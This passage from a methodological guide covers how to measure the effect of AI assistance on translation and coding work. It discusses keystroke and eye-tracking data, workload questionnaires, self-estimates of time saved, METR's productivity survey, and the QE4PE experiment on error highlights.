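
These data can show what someone was doing during a pause. After typing "ot", the Spanish translator paused for 3.8 seconds, looking back and forth between the source and the translation, and then typed "ros empleados" with little hesitation. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that the translator used the pause to work out the whole phrase. Without the eye tracker, the log would show only that someone had stopped in the middle of a word. When an editor leaves a sentence unchanged, eye tracking can also show whether they compared the draft with the source or looked away from the screen.

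Eye tracking requires much more control over the working environment than keystroke logging. For *Measuring cognitive effort in post-editing* (2024), Rojo López, Vicente López and Tangsgaard Hvelplund covered the windows, used constant artificial light, seated participants in fixed chairs and calibrated the tracker for each person. They recruited 52 professionals and students but kept data from only 38. They excluded five of the others because they had looked at the screen for too little of the session or the tracker had failed to follow their eyes. In the study by Moorkens, 22 recordings did not log properly, so the researchers lost the time and edit data for several participants.

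Eye tracking can also limit the task. Moorkens's team chose familiar topics so that participants would not need to look anything up, because a web browser would have complicated the recording. In Rojo López and colleagues' study, participants could search the internet, and the professionals spent 28% to 29% of their time doing so. A set-up that rules out searching may therefore leave out a large part of normal work.

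Even with good recordings, different eye measures can disagree. Moorkens describes an experiment in which ten people worked with an interactive system that updated its suggestions as they edited. Their fixations were shorter on average than in ordinary post-editing, which suggests less effort, but also more numerous, which suggests more effort. As with rules for idle time, the researcher should choose the main measure in advance. Pupil size is a poor choice for most studies because it reacts with a delay and the effect of mental effort is hard to separate from other influences. O'Brien tried it for translation tasks and abandoned it.

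The large number of fixations can make a result look more certain than it is. In a study by Rojo López and colleagues, half the participants corrected a neural translation of a 191-word newspaper article, and the others corrected the output of an older statistical system. The study reports significantly longer fixations with the older system for both professionals and students. But the professionals' averages were almost identical, at 307 milliseconds for the neural system and 306 for the older one. Each participant used only one system, so the comparison depends on 38 people.

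They also found almost no correlation between fixation duration and total working time (0.04 to 0.06), and concluded that time may be a poor guide to mental effort. They reported these correlations as statistically significant, but values that small could not be significant with about 20 people per group. The calculation therefore probably used individual fixations, whose durations vary so much within one person that a strong correlation with total time was hardly possible.

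### Comparing pauses, gaze, time and ratings

In 2016, Nunes Vieira compared eye movements, pauses, editing time and editors' ratings of their own mental effort on the same post-editing task. All the measures correlated, but they fell into different groups. Seconds per word, pauses per word and fixations per word were closely related and were the most consistent across editors. All three tend to rise when someone spends longer on a sentence, for whatever reason, so their agreement is weaker evidence of mental effort than agreement between independent measures would be. Average fixation duration doesn't automatically rise with time, but it varied more between editors.

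Herbig, Pal and colleagues (2021), in *Translation, interpreting, cognition*, extended this comparison to heart and skin sensors. Ten professional translators corrected 30 German machine translations and rated the mental effort of each on a nine-point scale. The researchers tested how well the other measures predicted these ratings. The table gives the typical error in points, which is the square root of the published mean squared error. Always guessing the average rating would give an error of 1.43.

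| Measures used | Editor and segment unknown | Editor and segment known |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 1.25 | 1.03 |
| Editing time | 1.21 | 0.93 |
| Eyes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Heart | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Skin | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| All measures together | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Pauses alone were only slightly better than guessing the average. The sensors did much better, but the researchers had scaled most of their signals to each person's average, which they did not do for pauses or time. Once the model also included the editor and the segment, editing time was almost as good as the sensors.

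Heart and skin sensors therefore add little to the prediction of ratings in a study where the same people work on several texts in every condition. This conclusion is limited to these ten people, since the models had seen other data from each of them, and it depends on how accurate the ratings are. Eye tracking is still useful for studying where people look, for example whether they consult the source before accepting a sentence.

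### Effort scores from a language model

A newer approach uses a language model to help estimate mental effort. The translation tool in *CHORUS* calculates a "live effort" score from the initial pause, the editing time, deletions and cursor movements, the number of redone edits, and a stress level that ChatGPT-5.3 infers. The model bases the stress level on a psychological theory that relates emotions to a task's difficulty, ambiguity, risk and controllability. The tool uses the scores to decide which of the translator's edits should guide later suggestions.

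Thirty professional translators worked with both the tool and an ordinary chatbot. Their average effort score was 54.85 with the tool and 65.84 with the chatbot. This difference is not independent evidence that the tool reduced mental effort, because the score includes editing time. The translators finished 33.8% faster with the tool, so the score could have fallen even if their stress had stayed the same. They also reported a lower workload in a questionnaire, which supports the general direction of the result but doesn't show that the model can recognise which edits were stressful, as the tool requires.

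To validate the stress estimate, a researcher would need to test it separately from the rest of the score. The model should rate the same logs twice, with the study condition hidden, to show whether its estimates are stable. The researcher could then check whether the estimates predict translators' own ratings of each sentence better than editing time alone does. If they don't, editing time is preferable because it is simpler to measure and interpret.

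## Questionnaires and self-estimates of time saved

Editing logs record what people did, but researchers have to ask them how the work felt. People can report frustration, trust in a draft or the reason for an edit fairly well, because they experienced these things. They never did the same task without AI, so their survey answers about how much time it saved are guesses.

Users' satisfaction with a tool is a poor substitute for a measure of the time it saves them. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,989 developers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot. While 86% were satisfied with it, around 60% thought it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and estimated time savings was only 0.34. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied but reported saving half an hour or less, and over 100 reported saving at least two hours but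 were neutral or dissatisfied.

### The NASA Task Load Index

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland developed in the 1980s. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10% of the 2024 papers at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, used it. Participants rate a task on six scales from 0 to 100, in steps of 5. The table shows invented ratings from one translator who first translated from scratch and then corrected an AI draft.

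| Scale | What the person rates | From scratch | AI draft | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | 60 | 70 | 5 |
| Physical demand | Physical activity, here mostly typing | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 50 | 40 | 2 |
| Performance | Own success, from good (0) to poor (100) | 30 | 30 | 2 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work | 60 | 50 | 3 |
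| Frustration | Insecurity, irritation, stress, annoyance | 30 | 70 | 3 |
| **Unweighted score** | | **45** | **45** | |
| **Weighted score** | | **49** | **57** | |

The unweighted score is the average of the six ratings. For the weighted score, the translator also sees all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times the translator picks a scale is its weight, from 0 to 5:

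weighted score = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

The unweighted scores are identical, although the draft reduced typing and more than doubled frustration. The weighted score is higher for the draft, partly because physical demand has a weight of zero, which excludes the reduction in typing. A designer can't identify what to fix from either total, so researchers should report all six ratings.

NASA introduced the weights because people disagree about what makes work demanding. But weighting takes extra time, and its benefit is uncertain. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies, 29 of which compared weighted and unweighted scores. The unweighted version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021), in *Weight watchers*, describe weighting as a step for cases where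 the six scales are not roughly equal in importance. For most studies of editing, the unweighted version is good enough.

Critics also question whether the index needs six scales. Ratings on them often rise and fall together because, according to Hart, they measure aspects of the same thing. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that a single rating of workload could replace them, but NASA's manual reports that people agreed less with each other on a single rating. According to the HRI Scale Database's entry *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), the original publication reported neither a reliability measure nor a test of whether the answers fit the proposed structure. The best reason to keep the separate scales is that they can show that a tool reduces typing but annoys its users.

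Participants should practise with the scales and then rate each task as soon as they finish it. They need to choose the weights only once for each type of task, after they have tried it. If rating would interrupt the work, the researcher can replay a recording afterwards and pause it for each rating. NASA's manual describes two simulator experiments in which ratings made during a replay correlated highly with those given during the task.

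The performance scale needs care because it runs from good to poor, which has confused some participants. Someone who means 10 but marks 90 adds 13 points to the unweighted score. The scale also measures only how well people think they did, so a translator who overlooks the missing *geen* may rate their own performance as very good.

The preceding task can also influence a rating, because moderately hard work feels easier after very hard work. Counterbalancing the order of conditions reduces this problem when a study compares them. Hart knows of no useful cut-off above which workload is too high, so a score of 57 is hard to interpret without a score from another condition.

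### Why estimates of saved time vary

Self-estimates can be wrong in either direction. Developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. But *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) describes an experiment in which programmers who built a web server with Copilot underestimated how much time it had saved them. Researchers therefore cannot correct self-estimates by subtracting a standard amount.

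The wording of the question also affects the estimate. In Rethink Priorities' *Adoption and Usage of LLMs Among U.S. Tech Workers* (2025), respondents estimated that they were 1.22 times as productive as before they used language models, a gain of 22%. They also estimated that without the models their productivity would fall to 0.88 of its current level, which implies a gain of only 14% (1 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 1.14). Both estimates could be right if respondents had learned skills from the models that they would keep without them.

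Answer options can rule out some results. In a survey of developers at BNY Mellon about Copilot, the options ran from "No time savings" to "2+ hours per week". Developers who thought Copilot slowed them down had no way to report it, and those who saved two hours a week gave the same answer as those who saved ten.

Results can also change a lot from one year to the next. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in surveys by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said they saved ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Coding tools improved over that time, so the real savings probably didn't fall that much. The two surveys may have reached different developers, or developers may have started comparing their work with the previous year's AI-assisted work instead of with work without AI.

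Leaving out people who skipped a question can make a survey result look stronger. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 developers, of whom 44 estimated a productivity gain of at least 25%. That is 77% of everyone surveyed, but 98% of the 45 who answered the question.

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

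In May 2026, METR published a survey that tried to define the gain more carefully. Between February and April, 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers answered questions about their use of AI. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, based on how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. METR also asked about the gain in value in three ways:

- how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's
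- how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, the team would need as a replacement
- what fraction of the value of their work respondents would have produced without AI.

The median gains in value ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold. METR had expected them to be lower than the gains in speed, because people use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that matter less. In one of its examples, someone spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours (36 + 4 × 30), so the gain in speed is 3.9-fold even if the website is worth very little.

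The three questions also served as a consistency check. Someone who would have needed two months to match last month's value should say that they would have produced half of it without AI. METR gave a response one penalty point if the two answers differed by a factor of two, and a second point if they differed by a factor of four. Other inconsistencies, such as working hours that added up to far more than 100%, also added points. METR removed 10 of the original 359 responses that had more than five points. About a third of the respondents had no points.

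Answers to the three value questions were moderately correlated, but their medians differed more than METR had expected. The median gain in speed also depended somewhat on how strictly METR filtered the responses. Even perfectly consistent answers could be inaccurate, since a person who mistakenly believes that AI doubles their output can answer all three questions consistently.

METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of the gains. Its own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the overestimates in the 2025 trial, though they may also do different work. METR also checked the claims of seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect published work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. In two other cases, it doubted that AI agents could do what the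 respondents described.

The sample is another weakness. METR recruited mainly through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its employees' contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. People with strong views on AI may have been more willing to finish a long questionnaire. About 70% of participants were paid, which may have attracted some less interested people but doesn't make the sample representative.

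The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak support for the reported gains, because nobody had to pay, an AI model had estimated the salaries, and employers receive much of the benefit. The survey is useful evidence of what frequent AI users believe, but it cannot establish that their work became twice as valuable.

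### Accepted suggestions and perceived productivity

Companies that sell coding assistants can easily count how many suggestions users accept. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub, which makes Copilot, tested whether such counts predict how productive people feel. They emailed a survey to 17,420 users of a free preview of Copilot, matched 2,047 responses to usage records, and calculated each person's perceived productivity from 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot."

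The best predictor of perceived productivity was the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that the user accepted. The correlation was 0.24, so acceptance rate accounted for only about 6% of the variation between users (0.24²). The share of accepted suggestions that remained unchanged after ten minutes had no correlation with perceived productivity. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that code can be useful as a template even if the programmer rewrites it. People may also feel productive whenever the tool offers something plausible, whether or not it helps them finish.

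The correlation between acceptance rate and perceived productivity doesn't show that either one measures output. Repetitive tasks or accepting code without reading it could raise both the acceptance rate and the feeling of speed. Ziegler and colleagues warn that perceived productivity may differ from actual productivity. They cite an experiment with 25 participants that found no significant correlation between survey answers and the time people took to complete tasks.

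The acceptance rate is also easy to manipulate. Suppose users accept 27 of every 100 suggestions, about the rate in the study. If the company split each of those 27 into two halves and users accepted both, the rate would rise to 54 of 127, or 43%, even though users would receive the same code.

*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) found that, among scientists who program, those who reported accepting more lines of AI-generated code at once also felt more productive. Each person gave both answers, so general enthusiasm for AI could have raised both.

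Records of finished work don't always support the feeling of greater productivity. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) describes a study of 703 code repositories at NAV IT, a Norwegian public-sector organisation. Developers felt more productive with AI, but neither the number of code changes they saved nor the number of lines they added rose significantly. These counts don't measure quality or difficulty, so the developers may still have been right. A randomised trial that also checked quality could show whether people who felt more productive had gained more.

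### Questions for a study

The following questions cover both what people experienced and what they have to estimate.

| When to ask | Question |
|---|---|
| Before chance decides the condition | How many minutes would this task take you with AI? How many without? |
| Right after every task | Without checking the clock, how many minutes did you spend on it? |
| Right after a task with AI | Without AI, would it have taken less time, the same time or more time? By how many minutes? |
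| At the end of the month | Without AI, how long would you have needed to produce work of the same value? |
| While replaying the log | You deleted "not" here. What led you to do that? |
| While replaying the log | You left this sentence unchanged. What, if anything, did you check? |

Estimates made before each task are especially useful in a study that also times people without AI. Suppose a translator predicts that each text would take 50 minutes without AI, and the texts done with AI take 38 minutes on average. This suggests a saving of 24%. If similar texts in the control condition take only 40 minutes, the saving is 5%, and most of the apparent gain came from the translator's pessimistic forecast.

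Speed and value need separate questions because "productivity" can mean either. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes a reported fourfold productivity gain among employees of the AI company Anthropic, and argues that informed employees would put the equivalent speed-up of their labour closer to 1.5-fold. METR suggests asking managers about value as well, since they may be less biased. Managers still have to guess what their team would have done without AI.

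The wording of a question should not suggest a preferred answer. "How much time did AI save you?" implies that it saved some. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) identifies similar problems in a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The survey asked whether a new model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest probability option was "<50%". One heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic then followed up with the five people whose answers implied that the model was more capable. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but warned that such conversations can push people towards the expected answer. It's safer to follow up with everyone, or with a random selection.

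The researcher should also choose logged edits for discussion by a fixed rule, such as every tenth edit plus some unchanged sentences, because picking only striking edits would distort the picture of the work. A participant's explanation may be incomplete even when it is sincere, as with translators who denied that highlights had influenced them, so the researcher should compare it with the log.

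### Recall, novelty and the wish to please

Memory becomes less reliable over longer periods. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks employees what percentage of their work involved AI 12 months earlier. Someone who doesn't remember may start from today's percentage and subtract a plausible change. The answers will then show growth because the respondents expected it. METR's respondents had the same difficulty when they estimated a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025. Asking the same people every month avoids this problem, though some will drop out.

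A new tool can produce enthusiasm that soon fades, or frustration that disappears with practice. Researchers can't distinguish either from a lasting effect with a single questionnaire in the first week. They should repeat it after several weeks and record how long each person has used the tool.

Participants may also give the answers they think the researcher wants, especially if the researcher made the tool or works for their employer. Anthropic's questionnaire begins with a field for the employee's name, while the survey at BNY Mellon was anonymous. Employees may instead understate their savings if they fear that management will raise their targets. An outside researcher can reduce both problems by using code numbers instead of names and, as with the logs, giving the employer only group results.

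## Testing whether assistance changes editing decisions

Some translation programs highlight words that may be wrong. If editors change many of the highlighted words, the tool may have found real errors, or the highlights may have prompted edits that nobody would otherwise have made. The editing log looks the same in both cases, and the editors may not know what influenced them. A researcher therefore needs to find out whether editors would have changed the same words without highlights.

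### The design of QE4PE

Sarti and colleagues designed the QE4PE experiment partly to test whether assistance changes editing decisions. They recruited 42 professional translators, half working from English into Italian and half from English into Dutch. For each language, three translators corrected the texts in advance to create one type of highlight, 12 did the editing that the researchers logged, and six judged the results.

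The texts were biomedical abstracts and social media posts. NLLB 3.3B, an open translation model from Meta, supplied the drafts. The 24 logged editors did three tasks:

- a practice task of 38 segments, in which everyone saw the same type of highlight
- the main task of 325 segments, with one of three types of highlight or none
- a final task of 50 segments, in which nobody saw highlights.

The researchers grouped the editors by their speed in the practice task, then assigned conditions at random so that each condition had one fast, one average and one slow editor per language. This balanced the conditions for speed, but not for how much each editor tends to rewrite.

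Before the main task, the researchers planted 13 errors in the drafts, including the missing *geen*, swapped numbers and wrong acronyms. Afterwards, the judges marked the remaining errors in 148 segments and rated the segments' quality, and the editors filled in a questionnaire. The researchers did not tell the editors which type of highlight they had.

### Three types of highlight

All highlights had two levels, for minor and major errors, and disappeared when the editor changed the word.

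- **Oracle highlights** came from the three translators who had corrected the drafts in advance. If two of them changed a passage, the researchers marked it as a minor error, and if all three did, as a major one. This was meant to be the best case for any automatic tool.
- **Supervised highlights** came from XCOMET-XXL, a model trained on errors that people had marked in other translations.
- **Unsupervised highlights** came from the translation model's own uncertainty. The researchers ran the model ten times with random parts switched off and measured how much the probability of each word varied. They highlighted the words with the most variation. This requires access to the inside of the translation model, which commercial providers may not offer.

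The automatic highlights agreed only loosely with the oracle ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the unsupervised method scored 0.23 for Italian and 0.31 for Dutch, and XCOMET scored 0.16 and 0.19. Individual translators from the oracle group averaged only 0.53 and 0.55, even though their own edits had helped determine the oracle highlights. Oracle highlights thus show where several people chose to edit, which isn't the same as a list of errors. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) warn against judging error detection by one person's annotations.

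### Edits inside and outside the highlights

The experiment uses two main measures of how closely edits follow highlights:

P(edit | highlight) = edited characters inside highlights ÷ all characters inside highlights

edit ratio = P(edit | highlight) ÷ P(edit | no highlight)

An edit ratio of 1 means editors changed highlighted and other text equally often, while a ratio of 4 means they changed highlighted text four times as often as other text.

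The first measure can be low even if the highlights are good. When an editor changes the Italian *traduttore* ("translator") to its feminine form *traduttrice*, most of the highlighted letters stay the same.

In Italian, the oracle highlights covered 15% of the characters. Editors who saw them changed 37% of the highlighted characters and 8% of the others, so the edit ratio was 0.37 ÷ 0.08 = 4.6. This ratio alone doesn't show whether they would have changed the same text without the highlights.

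### The projection test

Sarti and colleagues overlaid the highlights on the edits of the three people who had corrected the same drafts without highlights. In Italian, these editors had changed 18% of the characters that the oracle highlights covered and 3% of the others. The projected edit ratio was therefore 0.18 ÷ 0.03 = 6.

The table shows what these rates mean for a text of 1,000 characters.

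| | Editors saw the highlights | Highlights projected afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to the 150 highlighted characters | 56 | 27 |
| Edits to the other 850 characters | 68 | 26 |
| All edited characters | 124 | 53 |
| Edit ratio | 4.6 | 6.0 |

The projected ratio of 6 is good evidence that the oracle highlights were in useful places, because they predicted the edits of people who could not see them. But editors who saw the highlights changed more than twice as much text, so the highlights may also have caused edits.

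The ratio doesn't measure that influence. Editors who saw the highlights changed twice as many of the highlighted characters as those who didn't, but the proportional increase was even larger in the rest of the text, so their ratio was lower. About 60% of the additional editing was outside the highlights. Perhaps the highlights made people more critical of the whole text, or perhaps the three editors without highlights preferred to change less.

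A ratio above 1 can also arise by chance or from the choice of texts, so the researchers projected randomly placed highlights as a baseline. In Italian, the random highlights had an edit ratio of 1.2, even though they were just as likely to fall on good words as on bad ones. This happened because social media posts had both more highlights and more edits than biomedical abstracts. Within each type of text, the ratio was 1.0.

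| Type of highlight | Italian, seen | Italian, projected | Dutch, seen | Dutch, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 4.6 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Supervised | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Unsupervised | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Random | – | 1.2 | – | 1.1 |

All three types of highlight did better than the random baseline in both languages. But nobody saw the random highlights, so the experiment cannot show how often a highlight on a correct word leads to an unnecessary edit.

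### Opposite patterns in Italian and Dutch

Projection raised the edit ratio in Italian and lowered it in Dutch. Italian editors also changed more of the text with highlights (12% to 16%) than without them (5%), while Dutch editors changed less with highlights (9% to 11%) than without them (14%).

With oracle highlights, Dutch editors changed 26% of the highlighted characters, about the same as the projected 28%. But they changed only 6% of the other text, compared with 11% for editors without highlights. They may have trusted whatever the tool had not marked. Sarti and colleagues say the difference between the languages was consistent across all participants and suggest that culture may play a part.

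The figures for each speed group don't support that for Dutch. The following table, calculated from the published breakdown, compares the one editor in each group who had no highlights with the average of the three who did.

| Share of text edited | Italian, no highlights | Italian, highlights | Dutch, no highlights | Dutch, highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast group | 4% | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| Average group | 10% | 19% | 26% | 10% |
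| Slow group | 4% | 16% | 14% | 15% |

In Dutch, the fast and slow groups show almost no difference. The apparent effect comes from one person in the average group, who changed about a quarter of the text and made nearly 60% of all Dutch edits without highlights. Someone who rewrites that much will change many words that no tool would mark, which also lowers the projected edit ratio. The ratio was about 1.7 for this editor and about 5 for the fast editor.

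The Italian pattern is more convincing because all three editors without highlights changed less than the others in their speed group. But this would happen about one time in eight even if highlights had no effect.

The final task could help settle the question because nobody had highlights in it. If the Italian editors who had worked with highlights went back to changing little, the highlights probably caused the earlier edits. If they kept changing a lot, they were probably heavy editors to begin with. The data on Hugging Face include this task, so other researchers can make the comparison.

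### Planted errors and remaining errors

Someone who leaves a planted error uncorrected has clearly missed it, while an edit to a correct sentence may be a matter of taste. The table compares how often people corrected the planted errors, how much they edited, and how many major errors the judges still found on average.

| Highlights | Planted errors corrected (both languages) | Italian text edited | Major errors left, Italian | Dutch text edited | Major errors left, Dutch |
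|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 5% | 19 | 14% | 24 |
| Oracle | 63% | 12% | 6 | 10% | 32 |
| Supervised | 60% | 16% | 28 | 9% | 30 |
| Unsupervised | 60% | 13% | 42 | 11% | 18 |

Editors with highlights each corrected about two more of the 13 planted errors than editors without them. The share of planted errors that editors missed fell from 56% to around 40%, a relative reduction of about 30%. *From Insights to Impact* (Sarti, 2026) describes this as a 15–20% reduction in critical errors, but those figures are percentage points.

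If the highlights caused the improvement, it should appear mainly for errors that the tool marked. The results for the supervised highlights, which came from XCOMET, fit this pattern. XCOMET marked ten of the planted errors in at least one language, and the correction rate for these was 67% with highlights and 45% without. For the three errors it marked in neither language, the rate was 36% with highlights and 39% without.

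One of those three was an added word or phrase. All six editors without highlights corrected it, but only three of the six with supervised highlights did. Editors may have read unmarked text less carefully, though six people per condition are too few to be sure.

Other results fit the explanation less well. One segment contained two wrong acronyms, and no editor working without highlights corrected either. Editors with oracle highlights seem to have made seven of the 12 possible corrections, although only three of the 12 had a highlight. Noticing one wrong acronym may have led them to check the other, but they may also have been more careful in general.

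Highlights didn't help editors restore the missing negation. Three of the six editors without highlights restored it, compared with three who had supervised highlights, two who had oracle highlights and two who had unsupervised highlights. Both automatic methods had marked the place in both languages, but a missing word can only be marked by highlighting the words next to it, which look correct.

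The unsupervised method marked all 13 planted errors in both languages, but this probably overstates how well it finds ordinary errors. The researchers inserted the wrong words by hand, so the translation model was likely to be uncertain about them. It may be much more confident about its own mistakes.

All three comparisons also use the same six editors without highlights as the control group. If these six happened to be less careful than the others, every type of highlight would look helpful. The results on the planted errors are some evidence that highlights help people notice serious mistakes, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

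The judges' error counts show no such consistent benefit. Oracle highlights had the best result in Italian and the worst in Dutch, and the reverse was true of unsupervised highlights. Each figure comes from three editors, so differences between people are the simplest explanation. The counts do show that more editing doesn't guarantee a better text. Italian editors with unsupervised highlights changed more than twice as much as those without highlights, but their texts had twice as many major errors.

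### The evidence on speed

No type of highlight made editors consistently faster. Editors who were fast or slow in the practice task generally stayed that way. A statistical model of editing time explained 93% of the variation when it allowed for differences between editors and between segments, but only 41% when it did not.

According to the published analysis, highlights significantly increased the Italian editors' speed, but the model's coefficients in the appendix suggest the opposite. The model predicts editing time, so a positive coefficient means slower work. For Italian biomedical texts, the relevant terms add up as follows.

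| Highlights | Basic effect | Additional effect in Italian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | −0.79 | +0.91 | +0.12 |
| Supervised | +0.02 | +1.18 | +1.20 |
| Unsupervised | −0.07 | +0.48 | +0.41 |

All three totals are positive, and a larger share of highlighted text adds more time in every condition. For social media posts, only the oracle total is slightly negative, at −0.07. Italian editors with highlights also changed more text, which would fit slower work. Either the description or the table is wrong, and until somebody reruns the model, the experiment should not count as evidence that highlights save time.

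Sarti and colleagues also compared each editor's speed in the main task with their speed in the final task, which had no highlights. Of the editors who had used highlights in the main task, two thirds were slower with them on biomedical texts, by up to a factor of two, and two thirds were faster with them on social media posts, by up to a factor of three. But the final task contained only two biomedical documents, with 257 words in total. If these happened to be easy, everyone would seem to have been slower with highlights. The six editors who had no highlights in either task can be used to check for this, because highlights could not have caused a similar change in their speed.

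### What the editors believed

Of the 18 editors with highlights, one agreed that the highlights had influenced their choices and 12 disagreed. All three Italian editors with oracle highlights gave the lowest possible rating for influence, although as a group they had changed more than twice as much text as those without highlights. They may have been influenced without noticing, or they may have been right and would have edited as much without the highlights.

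Three of the 18 agreed that the highlights had helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. All three were in the slow Italian group, where the amount of editing also differed most.

The editors were generally unimpressed by the highlights, even those based on human corrections. One called them "more of an eye distraction", and some ignored them after noticing that they had missed errors. *Can Word-level Quality Estimation Inform and Improve Machine Translation Post-editing?*, a summary by the study's funder, Imminent, reports that editors found the unsupervised highlights the most useful. In the published questionnaire results, these averaged 2.7 out of 5 for usefulness, and the other two types averaged 2.0. With six ratings per type, this is weak evidence for preferring one method.

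### Highlights on better translations

NLLB 3.3B is now an old model, and the researchers deliberately chose texts that were hard for it to translate. They also kept only documents in which XCOMET detected 3 to 20 errors. Highlights may be less useful on a better system's output, because fewer of them will mark real errors.

Suppose a tool highlights 60% of wrong words and 5% of correct ones. In a 1,000-word draft with 100 wrong words, it highlights 60 of these and 45 correct ones, so 57% of its highlights are on wrong words. If a newer system produces a draft of the same length with only 20 wrong words, the tool highlights 12 of them and 49 correct ones. Only 20% of its highlights are then on wrong words, although it still highlights the same share of wrong and correct words.

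Sarti and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment on English-to-German translations, from which Shenoy and colleagues concluded that automatic highlights were not yet accurate enough to save time. The poor ratings for oracle highlights suggest that accuracy is not the only obstacle. Even with an accurate highlight, an editor has to read the rest of the sentence and work out what is wrong.

### Anchoring on AI suggestions

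AI output can also influence decisions even when nothing is highlighted. People who start from a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. In translation, an anchored editor would leave wording in a draft that they would not have chosen. A low edit rate could then reflect the draft's influence rather than its quality.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports this effect among crowd workers who received a language model's suggestions while labelling ambiguous material.

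*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) does not establish whether experts would be less susceptible, so its results may not apply to professional editors.

The effect may also depend on a person's attitude to AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked AI-generated labels for tables of emissions data. Those with more negative attitudes to AI changed more labels, including more that were already correct, but they overlooked fewer errors and were more accurate overall. More than half of the annotators skipped the questions about attitudes, so the pattern may not hold for everyone. Attitudes are still worth measuring before assigning people to conditions, because one sceptic in a group of three translators could noticeably raise the edit rate.

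The same study tested whether the accuracy of the AI's labels in the first three tables affected how people handled the next seven, and found no effect. This suggests that a few good or bad examples don't create lasting trust or distrust, at least within one short session.

How a tool presents its advice can also change editing. *AnchoredAI* (2025) compared AI comments attached to specific passages with advice in a chat window. Writers who received attached comments made more local edits, pasted fewer words and changed a smaller share of the text, while the quality of the revisions was similar. A researcher who measured only how much writers edited might conclude that the attached comments were less helpful, or that the drafts needed less work.

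### Randomising the highlights

A stronger test would show every editor some documents with highlights and some without, chosen at random. Each editor's usual amount of rewriting would then affect both conditions. Randomising whole documents is better than randomising single sentences, because a highlight in one sentence may change how carefully the editor reads the next.

Within the highlighted documents, the researcher could also remove some highlights from known errors and add some to correct words. The researcher could then compare four correction rates, for errors and correct words with and without highlights, to separate the tool's help from its unwanted influence. The figures in this table are invented.

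| | Highlighted | Not highlighted | Effect of the highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong words that editors change | 80% | 50% | 30 points more corrections |
| Correct words that editors change | 20% | 4% | 16 points more unnecessary edits |

At these rates, if 57 of 100 highlights are justified, the highlights would lead to about 17 additional corrections and 7 unnecessary edits. If only 20 are justified, as with the better translation system above, they would lead to 6 additional corrections and 13 unnecessary edits. Some unnecessary edits are harmless changes of style, but others introduce errors, so judges who don't know where the highlights were need to check these edits.

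False highlights should appear about as often as they do in the tool's normal use, because editors who see too many will start to ignore all highlights. The researcher should also tell participants beforehand that some highlights will be wrong and some errors will not be highlighted, and should correct any planted errors before a client uses the text.

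## Judging the quality of the corrected work

A 30% time saving may come from a useful tool or from editors who read carelessly, and the times look the same in both cases. The gains at Migros Bank are convincing partly because the quality ratings did not fall.

### Setting the standard in advance

The researcher should decide before the study how good the finished text has to be, so as not to be tempted afterwards to pick a standard that the faster condition happens to meet. Setting the standard is easier with a rating scale whose levels describe how much work a text still needs. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) uses such a scale, from 0 to 100. A translation rated 85 or above needs little or no proofreading, one rated 65 to 80 needs light proofreading, and one rated 45 to 60 is usable only after substantial revision.

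Researchers can use a pass rule to decide whether a rated text is acceptable. *Pterodactyl* (2026), a paper on automatic evaluation, counts a segment as error-free if its rating is at least 85 and nobody marked an error in it. For a patient leaflet, the researcher could add a rule that any wrong dose or reversed instruction fails the whole text, whatever its rating.

The plan should also state the largest acceptable loss of quality, such as two points in the average rating. Otherwise, a study too small to detect a serious loss may report "no significant difference", which readers will take to mean equal quality.

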